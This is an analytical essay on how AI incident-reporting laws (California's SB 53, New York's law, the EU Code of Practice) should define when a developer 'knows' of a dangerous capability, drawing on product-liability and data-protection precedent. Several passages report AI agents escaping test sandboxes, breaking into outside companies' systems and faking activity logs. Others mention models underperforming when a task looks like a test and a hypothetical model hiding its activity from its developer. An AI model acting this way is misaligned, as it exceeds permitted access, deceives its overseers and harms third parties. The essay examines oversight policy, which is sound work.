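New York's 72-hour reporting period can start with either a determination or a reasonable belief, according to the wording reproduced by IRMI, an insurance and risk management publisher. A determination is a decision that someone makes, often on a date recorded in a memo. A reasonable belief depends only on the facts the developer has learned, so it doesn't require anyone to decide or even believe anything.

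The 72 hours start when an engineer sees the positive result on 15 June, even if the engineer dismisses it. The report is therefore due on 18 June, 19 days earlier than under the strict reading of California's law.

A reasonable belief standard requires less certainty than actual knowledge, but somebody still has to read the evidence. If nobody opens the file until 30 June, the developer does not learn the result until then, and New York's 72 hours also start that day.

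New York's wording is odd in two ways. The 24-hour duty for imminent danger applies when a developer "discovers" the danger, so the most urgent report may require more certainty than the ordinary one. The ordinary duty is to report "any critical safety incident", so a developer that stays silent about a positive result breaks no reporting duty if the result was a false alarm. If the chance of a real incident is 78%, a silent developer is relying on the 22% chance that there was none. That is a poor risk to take when reporting takes little effort, but the law could have removed it by requiring developers to report the belief that an incident had occurred, even if it proved wrong.

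European data-protection law has dealt with this problem for longer. An organisation must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of a personal data breach. European guidance treats it as aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised the data. If an employee loses a memory stick holding unencrypted customer records, the company becomes aware of a breach when it realises the stick is missing, even if it never learns whether a stranger read them. This is because losing control of the data is itself a breach.

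The guidance allows an organisation a short investigation after the first alert, which should start as soon as possible, and doesn't count the organisation as aware during that time. But the organisation must assess the risk to the people affected within the 72 hours. The law firm Wyrick Robbins, in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines on examples*, warns clients that they probably can't get more time by investigating and assessing the risk first.

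AI law could most usefully borrow this separation of event from risk. Under the data-protection rule, an organisation must notify unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, so an organisation that is unsure about the risk reports. Under the American AI laws, a developer with the same doubt would not report, because increased catastrophic risk is part of the definition of a deception incident. If the data-protection approach had applied to the example, the 72 hours would have started on 9 June, when the colleague understood that the model had hidden its activity. The security team could have run its test while the company prepared the notice.

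The EU's Code of Practice requires less certainty still, because a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough.

### Putting numbers on the standards

None of these texts states a probability. *Merck* comes closest, noting that a fraud complaint fails unless its facts make intent to deceive "at least as likely as not". The majority used this to explain why investors must discover facts about intent before their two years to sue begin. That suggests a threshold of around 50% for discovery in that setting. Reasonable belief should not require much more, and may require less.

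The table applies each of the four standards to the example as if it were the test for whether the model has the capability. The entries are judgements about how a court would probably see each figure.

| Test results | Chance of the capability | Actual knowledge | Reasonable degree of certainty | Reasonable belief | Reasonable suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 20% | No | No | No | Arguable |
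| One positive | 78% | Probably not | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Two independent positives | 98% | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One positive, one independent negative | 53% | No | No | Arguable | Yes |
| One negative | 7% | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Three independent negatives | 0.8% | No | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, the first test is positive and the second is negative. The chance that the model has the capability is still 53%, although teams are often tempted to relax after the second result. The positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one. The test rarely gives false alarms, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 14. It often misses the capability, so a negative result divides them by only about three.

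The figures also depend on the starting estimate. If the team had started at 2%, the same positive result would have raised the chance to only 22%, which is hardly enough for reasonable belief. Two developers could therefore get the same result but have different duties. A developer in trouble will be tempted to say it had always thought the capability very unlikely. Regulators could discourage this by requiring developers to record their estimates before testing.

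Even 0.8% doesn't prove that the capability is absent, which matters for rules that require a developer to rule one out. The figure is also usually too low, because it assumes that the tests miss the capability independently. Tests by the same team tend to share prompts, tools and time limits. If the first test stops the model before it can finish an attack, the third will probably do the same. A model that performs below its ability when a task looks like a test may do so in every test.

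If all the misses have the same cause, three negative results provide no more evidence than one, and the chance that the model has the capability stays at 7%. More realistically, only some of the misses share a cause. Suppose the developer's set-up hides the capability from every test in one in five models that have it, and each test detects it 87.5% of the time in the rest. A single test still detects the capability 70% of the time overall, but three negatives now leave a 5.6% chance that the model has it, seven times the figure for independent tests.

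The same problem occurs in software testing. At a California hearing on 10 August 2026, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru described a 16-year-old bug in widely used video software that automated tests had missed despite running past the faulty line about 5 million times. If each run had had an independent one-in-a-million chance of catching the bug, the chance of them all missing it would have been below 1%, so the runs must have shared a blind spot.

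Repeated positive results can all come from the same error, such as a fault in the scoring software. A developer that wants to know whether its positive result is real should repeat the test with a different method, for example by giving the model more time or asking another team to design the second test.

### Should the law wait for actual knowledge?

The developer has had fair warning because it has seen the positive result of 15 June, even though someone on its security team may honestly think the result is a false alarm. This weakens one argument for waiting, which is that it seems harsh to fine a company for failing to believe something its own experts disputed. The burden of reporting is also small. Counsel Stack lists four things a report to California must contain: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.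 The report is exempt from the state's public records law.

The fair-warning argument is stronger against one item on that list, the requirement to give reasons why the incident "qualifies". A developer that is 78% sure has to answer as if it had already decided that the incident does. Adding a box marked "suspected" would fix this.

Supporters of actual knowledge can also say that it gives the deadline a clear starting point. But awareness is a state of mind, and the company controls most of the evidence of it, so the date on which an engineer became convinced by a test result is harder to establish than the date of the result. Tavares, in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, calls the word "aware" "a bit vague" and asks whether an organisation must document when it became aware or can simply state the date. After *Sulyma*, a court would have to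 infer actual knowledge from the files people opened and the messages they sent, which is much the same evidence it would use to decide whether they had a reasonable belief.

A serious objection to requiring developers to report every alarm is that regulators would be overwhelmed by weak reports. Suppose only 2% of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. The test would raise 63 alarms, of which 49 would be false. A reasonable-belief standard would filter out most of these, because a single alarm means only a 22% chance that the model has the capability. A second, independent positive would raise the chance to 80%, and a report would then be due. In California, the present problem looks more like too few reports than too many. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear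 whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

The main argument for reasonable belief is early warning. If the capability in the example is real, New York hears about it by 18 June and California perhaps not until 7 July. How much certainty to require should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of reporting an incident that turns out not to be one, and M the cost of staying silent about a real one. If the chance of a real incident is p, reporting is worthwhile when

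p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold for reporting is 50%. If silence is nine times as harmful as a false report, the threshold is 10%. Nine times seems a low estimate for a short, confidential report about a possible catastrophe. At that ratio, the developer should already report at a probability of 20%, before running the test, but a single negative result would bring the probability below the threshold. This reasoning favours reasonable belief over actual knowledge as the standard, and arguably supports reasonable suspicion.

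Critics can reply that early reports contain little information and take staff away from dealing with the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, partly accept this. They think many events could have longer deadlines, and that the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later where a fast report would interfere with containing an incident. That would keep the burden of early reporting low and preserve most of the benefit of early warning.

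### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July 2026. Arnold and Llerena examined each part of the definition of a critical safety incident and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Only the deception category could apply, because the others require kinds of actual harm that had not occurred.

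They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, because the agents had got past its restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But the agents might instead have been using every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exclusion for evaluations probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills on a set task, not deception or an attack on a real company. The material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest requirement to meet, because the financial harm was limited, nobody was hurt, and most improvements in a model's capabilities increase its potential for harm to some extent.

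KQED read the exclusion more broadly in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which described the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the text, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". On the broader reading, a developer would never have to report a deception that happened during a test, even if the test had nothing to do with deception.

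California's officials reached the same conclusion as Arnold and Llerena with less hesitation. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither remark identifies the part of the definition that the incident failed to meet. Snow's office receives the reports, but the attorney general enforces the law and has announced an investigation into the hack.

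More evidence also emerged after Snow spoke. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published an investigation that found the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This is strong evidence on whether the agents had tried to hide anything, the question Arnold and Llerena had found least clear in July.

Even so, a different knowledge standard might not have changed the outcome. Suppose that in July a careful observer put the chance of deception at 70% and the chance that the episode demonstrated a material increase in catastrophic risk at 30%. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 21%. Raising the first figure to 95% after the August findings increases the combined chance to only 29%. A company with those estimates would not have had actual knowledge of a critical safety incident, and probably not a reasonable belief in one either. Someone who thinks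 that an unsupervised break-in at another company plainly shows increased catastrophic risk would put the second figure much higher and conclude that OpenAI should have reported. Changing the knowledge standard would not resolve this disagreement, which is mostly about what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means.

Arnold and Llerena object to the definition itself. Determining whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an episode points to greater danger, often requires information that only an investigation can produce. Reports are supposed to give governments that information, yet the law requires the developer to have it before a report is due. They would make reporting depend on how much an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures would all be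 candidates for reporting.

This would cover the Hugging Face incident, but the "unexpected" test is open to dispute, because a developer that had predicted a break-in could say that it learned nothing new. Regulators would need to refine the categories to deal with this, and Arnold and Llerena want them to have the power to do so.

OpenAI has proposed a more concrete trigger. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The law would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A developer could often establish this from its own logs and the victim's, without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone or how much catastrophic risk had increased. Moving from reasonable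 belief to knowledge would then take perhaps a few days of checking. But the proposal is narrow. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the March example, in which the model deceived only its own developer.

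## What a developer should have known, and the incentive not to look

If the security team in the March example had never run its test, there would have been no positive result to know about or to base a reasonable belief on. Under either standard, a company may therefore have fewer duties if it learns less about its model.

Constructive knowledge deals with this by also counting as knowledge what reasonable care would have revealed, but it applies only where the company had a duty to find out. Nobody would say that a visiting electrician who noticed the gap in the monitoring log on 10 March should have known what it meant. The developer is in a different position because checking what its models do is its job.

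A narrow version of that duty requires a developer to follow up leads, such as the gap in the log. A broad version requires it to investigate even when nothing seems wrong, for example by testing every new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon.

### Where the duty comes from

Manufacturers of ordinary products have the broad duty. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated it in a landmark asbestos case, *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation from 1936 to 1969 and died of lung disease caused by asbestos dust. A jury found six manufacturers liable for failing to warn him, and they appealed, arguing that the danger was not foreseeable until about 1968.

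The judges replied that a manufacturer must know its product as an expert would, which includes keeping up with published research. Dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects on people had appeared before 1935. A manufacturer must also test its product as thoroughly as is "commensurate with the dangers involved", and may not wait for others to report dangers. None of the six manufacturers had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who used it.

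The manufacturers relied on a 1945 survey of shipyard workers that had found only three cases of asbestosis. But 95% of the workers examined had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to 25 years or more to show. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found asbestosis in almost half. AI testers make a similar mistake when they stop a model before it has time to finish a task. A court that holds a developer to an expert's knowledge would expect the developer to notice that the test was too short.

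In *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1998), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court limited the duty. Florence Vassallo had received silicone breast implants in 1977, one of which ruptured. In the manufacturer's toxicity tests, the gel had passed after seven and 30 days but failed after 90. The company kept using the gel, and the court saw no sign that it ever repeated the 90-day test.

The court upheld the jury's finding of negligence. It also changed a Massachusetts rule that had presumed manufacturers to know every risk of their products, even those nobody could have discovered. A manufacturer would no longer be liable under that rule for failing to warn of risks it could not reasonably have foreseen, or could not have discovered by reasonable testing before sale. The judges reasoned that the law should encourage conduct people are capable of, and that nobody can warn of a hazard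 no test could have found.

Under this approach, failing to test matters only if the test would have revealed something useful. A developer that carelessly skips a test on a harmless model has no constructive knowledge, because there was nothing to find. Someone who accuses a developer of constructive knowledge therefore has to show what the missing test would have found. That should be easier with AI than with implants. If the developer has kept the model's weights, an investigator can run the missing test on the same model years later, using only the methods available when the test was skipped.

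The closest match to the AI reporting duties is a rule about consumer products. American companies must tell a federal regulator immediately when they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a dangerous defect, which is close to New York's "reasonable belief" standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2019) adds constructive knowledge in its regulations, treating a company as knowing what it would have known if it had checked complaints and other reports with due care, including what a reasonably quick investigation would have found. The commission's *Imputed knowledge* rule had the same wording in February 2026.

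The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2012) explains that the definition of "knowing" used for penalties also covers what a reasonable person could have learned by taking due care. Legislators can therefore write this standard, called constructive knowledge, into a definition. If Congress did this in the FRONTIER Act, the bill's ban on "knowingly" making inaccurate statements would also cover developers who were sincere but careless.

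The consumer-product rule mostly applies once a company has information worth investigating. It would require a developer to investigate the gap in the log promptly, but would do less about a developer that had no such information because it had never tested the model.

### How much testing is reasonable

Some tests are too much to ask. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, cites a calculation that it would take six million rodents to prove, with 95% confidence, that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals at human levels of exposure. Testing every possible way of using a model would be just as impractical.

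The EU's Code of Practice offers the most concrete standard for AI. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art elicitation. It must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools that real users will have. A developer worried about well-funded criminals would therefore have to try fine-tuning.

The Code is voluntary, but it may influence courts outside the EU. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so voluntary standards can carry legal weight without a new statute. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the U.S. standards agency NIST. Industry guidance could be evidence in the same way. For example, the Frontier Model Forum has described when large developers test more thoroughly, which would make it harder for one of them to call such testing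 excessive.

Other developers' practices are also evidence, but following them isn't a complete defence. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. This was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend leaving out fine-tuned versions merely by showing that its competitors did the same. It would also struggle to justify short security tests, given how little AISI's longer runs cost.

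Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the tugboat decision, later expressed the idea as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

Suppose a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding that ability, in which case the developer must spend $50 million on safeguards. On average, testing and acting on the result costs $1 million + 10% × $50 million = $6 million. Suppose also that a model with the ability but without the safeguards has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, all of which the safeguards would prevent. Testing and acting on the result then prevents an average of 10% × 10% × $1 billion = $10 million in damage, which is more than the $6 million cost, so a reasonable developer would test. If the chance of damage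 were 5%, the benefit would be only $5 million, and under the formula a developer could reasonably skip the test.

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack precisely, so the formula helps mainly when one side far outweighs the other, as when a cheap test could detect a grave danger.

Developers can fairly object that there is no settled standard for testing capabilities, so they have to guess what a court will demand. Wagner noticed the same problem with chemicals, because a manufacturer gains less from testing when a jury may decide years later that its programme fell slightly short. This uncertainty is a good reason for a regulator to publish minimum tests. It does not excuse a developer that ran no tests, because a court can recognise that failure without deciding which test is best.

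Smaller developers may say that they can't afford to do what the largest companies do. *Borel* doesn't help them much, because it ties the amount of research required to the danger of the product. The objection is weak under the American AI statutes, since any company that can afford to train a model large enough to be covered can also afford a $1 million test. It is stronger under general negligence law, which could apply to a five-person company that adapts someone else's model. Wagner's proposal would let manufacturers buy research from one another or share the cost, and small AI companies could do the same.

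Testing methods also change quickly, so the best test today may look weak in a year. The fair standard is the methods available when the developer released the model. *Vassallo* applies this standard to testing before sale and adds a continuing duty to warn buyers of risks discovered afterwards. It doesn't settle whether a developer must retest an old model whenever someone publishes a better method. But if an outsider has just doubled the model's score on the developer's own test, the developer has reason to investigate, and ignoring the result would be hard to defend.

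### Wilful blindness

Constructive knowledge covers a developer that carelessly fails to look. If a developer avoids looking because it expects to find something, courts can treat its wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. The wilful blindness doctrine therefore matters most under laws that require actual knowledge, which probably include SB 53. *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), a book on criminal law, explains that the doctrine exists because, if ignorance were always an excuse, people could benefit from crime and escape punishment by keeping themselves ignorant.

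The U.S. Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a deep fryer made by SEB, a French company, and copied everything but its cosmetic features. The fryer it chose was sold overseas and carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he failed to find SEB's patent.

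According to the opinion on FindLaw, wilful blindness requires that a defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court had never applied this criminal-law doctrine in a civil patent case.

A developer could treat an outside evaluator as Pentalpha treated its lawyer, by withholding an alarming internal result and allowing too little time for the evaluator to find it independently. The evaluator's clean report would then be evidence against the developer.

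Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, that each release a model without testing whether a fine-tuned version could help someone make biological weapons. Alder had scheduled the test, but the engineer responsible left and nobody noticed that it never ran. Everyone at Alder assumed the model was harmless. At Birch, the head of biology warned that the fine-tuned version would almost certainly exceed the danger threshold. An executive who agreed with her cancelled the test so that the company would have no result to report. Alder was careless and should have known what its model could do, while Birch was wilfully blind.

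Suppose the head of biology at a third company, Cedar, puts the chance at 20%, and an executive cancels the test for the same reason as at Birch. Cedar's avoidance is just as deliberate, but 20% is hardly a "high probability". The Court said that a defendant who merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk is reckless, and that wilful blindness requires more, so Cedar might escape a finding of wilful blindness. The Court also criticised the lower court for not requiring active efforts to avoid the truth, so a company that never planned a test might escape one too.

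Congress defined "knowingly" more widely in the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money. There, the term covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance of the truth, and reckless disregard of it. The government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. This definition would probably cover Cedar as well as Birch. It would still not cover Alder unless Alder's failure to check the schedule was extreme enough for a court to call it reckless.

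A company can also develop a culture in which nobody forms a suspicion strong enough for wilful blindness. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" while formal procedures continued as usual. Wilful blindness suits such cases poorly because it requires a belief. Constructive knowledge works better because a court can ask what a competent organisation would have found without deciding what anyone privately thought.

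### Why ignorance can pay

The law may do more than fail to punish ignorance. It may reward it, as Wagner argued about toxic chemicals in 1997. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Learning that a model has a dangerous capability creates costly duties.
2. The developer largely controls whether it learns this.
3. A developer that doesn't learn it faces little or no penalty for its ignorance.
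4. Developers respond to such differences in cost.

If all four are true, a law based on what developers actually know will lead them to test less, or less well.

Most of the cost in the first premise comes from safeguards and delayed releases. An incident report is only a short form, but once a test shows that a model has passed a threshold, a company's own safety framework may require the company to spend heavily.

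The second premise is strongest for models that a developer uses only in-house. After release, users and outside testers may find the capability themselves.

The third premise fitted chemicals well. A victim had to prove that a product caused the illness, which required scientific research that often only the manufacturer could do. A manufacturer that did no research could usually avoid liability, while one that found a danger created evidence for the people suing it. But Wagner cites cases in which courts lost patience with this. The chemical company Alcolac had agreed to monitor its emissions but never installed the equipment, and the court observed that this misconduct was why nobody could measure people's exposure. Ignorance probably protects AI developers less, because outsiders can discover a released model's capability within days, whereas cancer may take decades to appear.

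The fourth premise is only partly true. Developers also test to improve their products, protect their reputations and avoid doing harm. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, although it arguably had no legal duty to do so. But the commercial motive is weaker for the tests that matter most here. Customers want to know whether a model can write software, but few will pay more because someone has fine-tuned it to help with weapons and measured how well it does.

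Wagner argues persuasively that liability law discourages safety testing, but she gives little indication of how much. Her main evidence is that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. This shows that companies weren't testing, but tests cost money under any law, so the law may not be the only reason. She also noted that nobody appeared to have studied how liability rules affect safety testing for delayed harms.

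In the earlier example of the biological-weapons test, testing costs the developer $6 million on average, including the 10% chance of having to spend $50 million on safeguards. Under an actual-knowledge rule, skipping the test costs the developer nothing, so it has a $6 million incentive to skip a test that would have prevented an average of $10 million in damage to other people.

Now suppose the law punishes a developer for what it should have known. If the model has the capability and the developer hasn't found it, there is a 30% chance that someone else will expose it later, and the developer will then pay a $400 million penalty. With a 10% chance that the model has the capability, not testing now costs the developer an average of 10% × 30% × $400 million = $12 million, so the developer tests.

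The developer might also choose a weak test, which costs $200,000 and finds the capability in only 20% of the models that have it. The table shows the average cost of each choice in millions of dollars, assuming the full test never misses the capability.

| Rule | Full test | Weak test | No test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | 6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Should have known; courts expect the full test | 6 | 10.8 | 12 |
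| Should have known; courts accept the weak test | 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Should have known; courts expect the full test, but the penalty is $1 million | 6 | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| Actual knowledge, plus a $10 million fine for not running the full test | 6 | 10.2 | 9 |

In the third row, the developer runs only the weak test. The courts accept this as reasonable testing, and they treat even a developer that skips the test as knowing only what it would have revealed. The effectiveness of a should-have-known rule therefore depends on what testing the courts consider reasonable.

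The fourth row is close to current law in New York and Illinois, where the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. Adding "should have known" to those statutes would raise the average cost of not testing from nothing to $30,000. At a 30% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make the full test worthwhile. Lawsuits after a disaster could cost that much, but a company can go bankrupt before it pays.

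The incentive not to test is also strongest where wilful blindness doesn't apply. Wilful blindness requires a belief that the fact is highly probable, and the developer in the table thinks there is only a 10% chance that its model has the capability. This is true even if it skips the test specifically to avoid finding out.

### Making it worthwhile to look

The table's last row assumes that a regulator requires the full test and that auditors catch 90% of the developers that skip it. A fine of about $7 million would then be enough to make the full test cheaper than no test. The fine can be far below $200 million because an auditor can see that a test is missing whether or not the model is dangerous. The penalty for undiscovered capabilities falls on only 3% of developers that don't test, because the model must have the capability and someone must expose it.

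Wagner proposed a different way of enforcing minimum tests. If a manufacturer had not done them, the law would presume that its product caused the victim's illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If it had done comprehensive tests, published the results and found little risk, it would be immune from liability even if later research showed that the product was harmful. Manufacturers would have five to ten years to prepare. Her later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2022), argues that liability rules should make companies rigorously investigate harms they have chosen not to learn about.

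An AI version could presume that an untested model had the capability in question. The immunity is harder to apply to AI, because people keep finding better ways to draw out an old model's abilities. Immunity could reasonably protect a developer that tested its model well against the claim that it should have known more on release day, but not if the developer ignores what people discover afterwards.

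Companies may also do no more than the minimum tests. Wagner accepted that her scheme might give a manufacturer with a worrying early result little reason to investigate further, but she thought clear requirements mattered more. This compromise looks worse for AI, because tests with a fixed token limit would miss more of what each new generation of models can do. A regulator would need to revise its minimum tests at least as often as developers release major models.

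Periodic reports are less demanding. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip a risk assessment, or do it badly, if a duty to report depends on it and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They favour regular reports on models that are not yet public, and note that groups such as METR expect these to reduce the pressure to rush assessments before a release. The quarterly summaries that state laws already require are a start. Requiring each summary to list the standard tests that the developer did not run would improve them with little extra work.

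But periodic reports would not remove the incentive in the worked case. Nearly all the cost of finding the capability comes from the $50 million in safeguards, which the developer must pay for however easy the reporting is. Regular reports help mainly by letting a regulator see which developers aren't looking for such capabilities.

Harsh penalties for what a developer should have known can discourage it from reporting what it later finds. Suppose a developer skips the test in March and discovers the capability by accident in September, before anyone outside has noticed. If it reports, it pays the $400 million penalty for what it should have known in March, plus $50 million for safeguards, for a total of $450 million. If it stays silent, it has a 30% chance of paying $400 million, which is $120 million on average. Doubling the penalty to $800 million would make silence more attractive, because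 reporting would cost $850 million and silence an average of $240 million.

A reduced penalty for developers that come forward would help. In this example, it would have to be below $70 million for reporting to cost less than silence. It should also be above $10 million, because otherwise a developer that expected to discover any problem before outsiders did could save money by skipping the test in March and confessing later. Regulators won't know these figures in practice, but the example suggests that the discount should be large but well short of a full pardon.

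This approach has some academic support. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that a company's criminal liability should depend on how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a cap on liability, like the one American nuclear operators have had since 1957, could encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. A cap would make disclosure less frightening, but one set too low would recreate the situation in the fourth row of the table.

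Penalties discourage disclosure, and so does scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. They suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. That would suit common weaknesses better than a single dangerous model, which a regulator needs to be able to identify. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive what the others contribute. This gives a company a reason to join, though perhaps not to share its most embarrassing findings.

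Legislators could also borrow a protection from consumer-product law. The Consumer Product Safety Commission tells companies not to delay a report until they are certain, and lets them deny in the report that the product is defective. California requires a report to say why the incident qualifies. A clause there stating that the report admits no fault would remove one reason a company's lawyers might give for waiting, with no downside for the state. Investigators could still use the facts in the report to look for other evidence, so a developer with something serious to hide would still hesitate.

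## Capabilities that nobody recognised

A developer may find and report a dangerous capability in September that its model already had in March. In the ordinary sense of the word, the developer didn't know about the capability in March, though others will probably say it did because the model already had it. A company can fail to know what its model can do in several ways, and some are much harder to excuse than others.

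Suppose a developer releases a model on 2 March that can break into a typical company's network without human help, and nobody at the developer realises this until 1 September. Any of five histories could lie behind those dates:

1. **Never tested.** Nobody at the developer tested the model's hacking ability.
2. **Tested too weakly.** The developer ran a test but stopped each attempt before the model had time to succeed.
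3. **Recorded but unread.** The model broke into a network during a test in February, and nobody opened the transcript.
4. **Read but misunderstood.** An engineer read the transcript and took the break-in for a fault in the test software.
5. **Undetectable.** No method that existed before August would have brought the ability out.

In each history, something different stopped people from recognising what the model could do. The table gives the likely verdict on whether the developer knew of the capability before 1 September, leaving wilful blindness aside.

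| What happened | Actual knowledge | Reasonable belief | Constructive knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never tested | No | No, unless staff had learned of the ability some other way | Yes, if a competent developer would have run a test that found it |
| Tested too weakly | No | Usually no; yes if the score was near the danger threshold and staff knew the test was weak | Yes, if a reasonable test would have found it |
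| Recorded but unread | No | No | Yes, from the day a competent developer would have read the record |
| Read but misunderstood | No | Yes, if a sensible reader would have understood it | Yes, on the same condition, or if a reasonable follow-up would have corrected the mistake |
| Undetectable | No | No | No |

Under an actual-knowledge standard, the answer is the same in every row. The company did not know about the capability, whether it ran no tests or every test anyone had invented. That is accurate, but it doesn't help decide which companies did something wrong.

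A reasonable-belief standard covers the engineer who read the transcript, but few others. It can occasionally cover staff whose test understated the model's ability. Suppose the developer's policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 60%, the model scores 55% in short runs, and the developer's last three models each gained at least ten points in longer runs. These facts would lead a sensible person who knew them to believe that the model is over the threshold. If the model had scored 20%, staff would have had no such reason to believe this, even if its true ability was just as high.

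Constructive knowledge is the only standard that distinguishes a capability nobody could have detected from one nobody bothered to test for. The other conclusions under this standard all depend on conditions, and some are easier to prove than others. A regulator that accuses a developer of skipping a test must prove what the test would have shown. If a transcript of the break-in has been in storage since February, the regulator only has to prove that someone should have read it.

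Whether a competent developer would have run a particular test can depend more on imagination than on money. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never given its models a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, three runs have a 99% chance of showing the behaviour at least once, so the test would have cost little. Anthropic thought of it only after its models had attacked real companies.

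### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic provides the best-documented example of a developer that recorded evidence and didn't read it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. On 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the security firm whose test environment it had been using, and on 30 July it published its account.

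Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known until that week that the test machines were connected to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either. The evidence had been in the transcripts for up to three months, and Anthropic conceded that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

The July search was incomplete because the AI agent used to find the relevant transcripts missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic came across the missed ones and found a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found nothing else as severe.

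The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that reporting duties begin when a company knows, and that Anthropic had shown "how expensive knowing is". The headline has the order of events wrong, because Anthropic found three of the four incidents within about a day of starting to look, and all four before the largest scan began. Most of the searching was to check that there were no others, and confirming an absence nearly always takes more work than finding something that is there. A developer could not use the 481 million figure to argue that looking for the first three would have been too expensive.

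The choice of standard would greatly affect when a report was due. Probably none of these incidents was a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt by the models to evade oversight. But suppose one had been, that it happened on 15 April, and that a competent developer would have reviewed the transcript within a week. If California's "discovering" includes constructive discovery, the 15 days would have started on 22 April and the report would have been due on 7 May. If it means actual discovery, the 15 days would have started on 24 July, when Anthropic learned the facts, and the report would have been due on 8 August. A 72-hour rule based on reasonable belief would also have run from 24 July, making the report due on 27 July.

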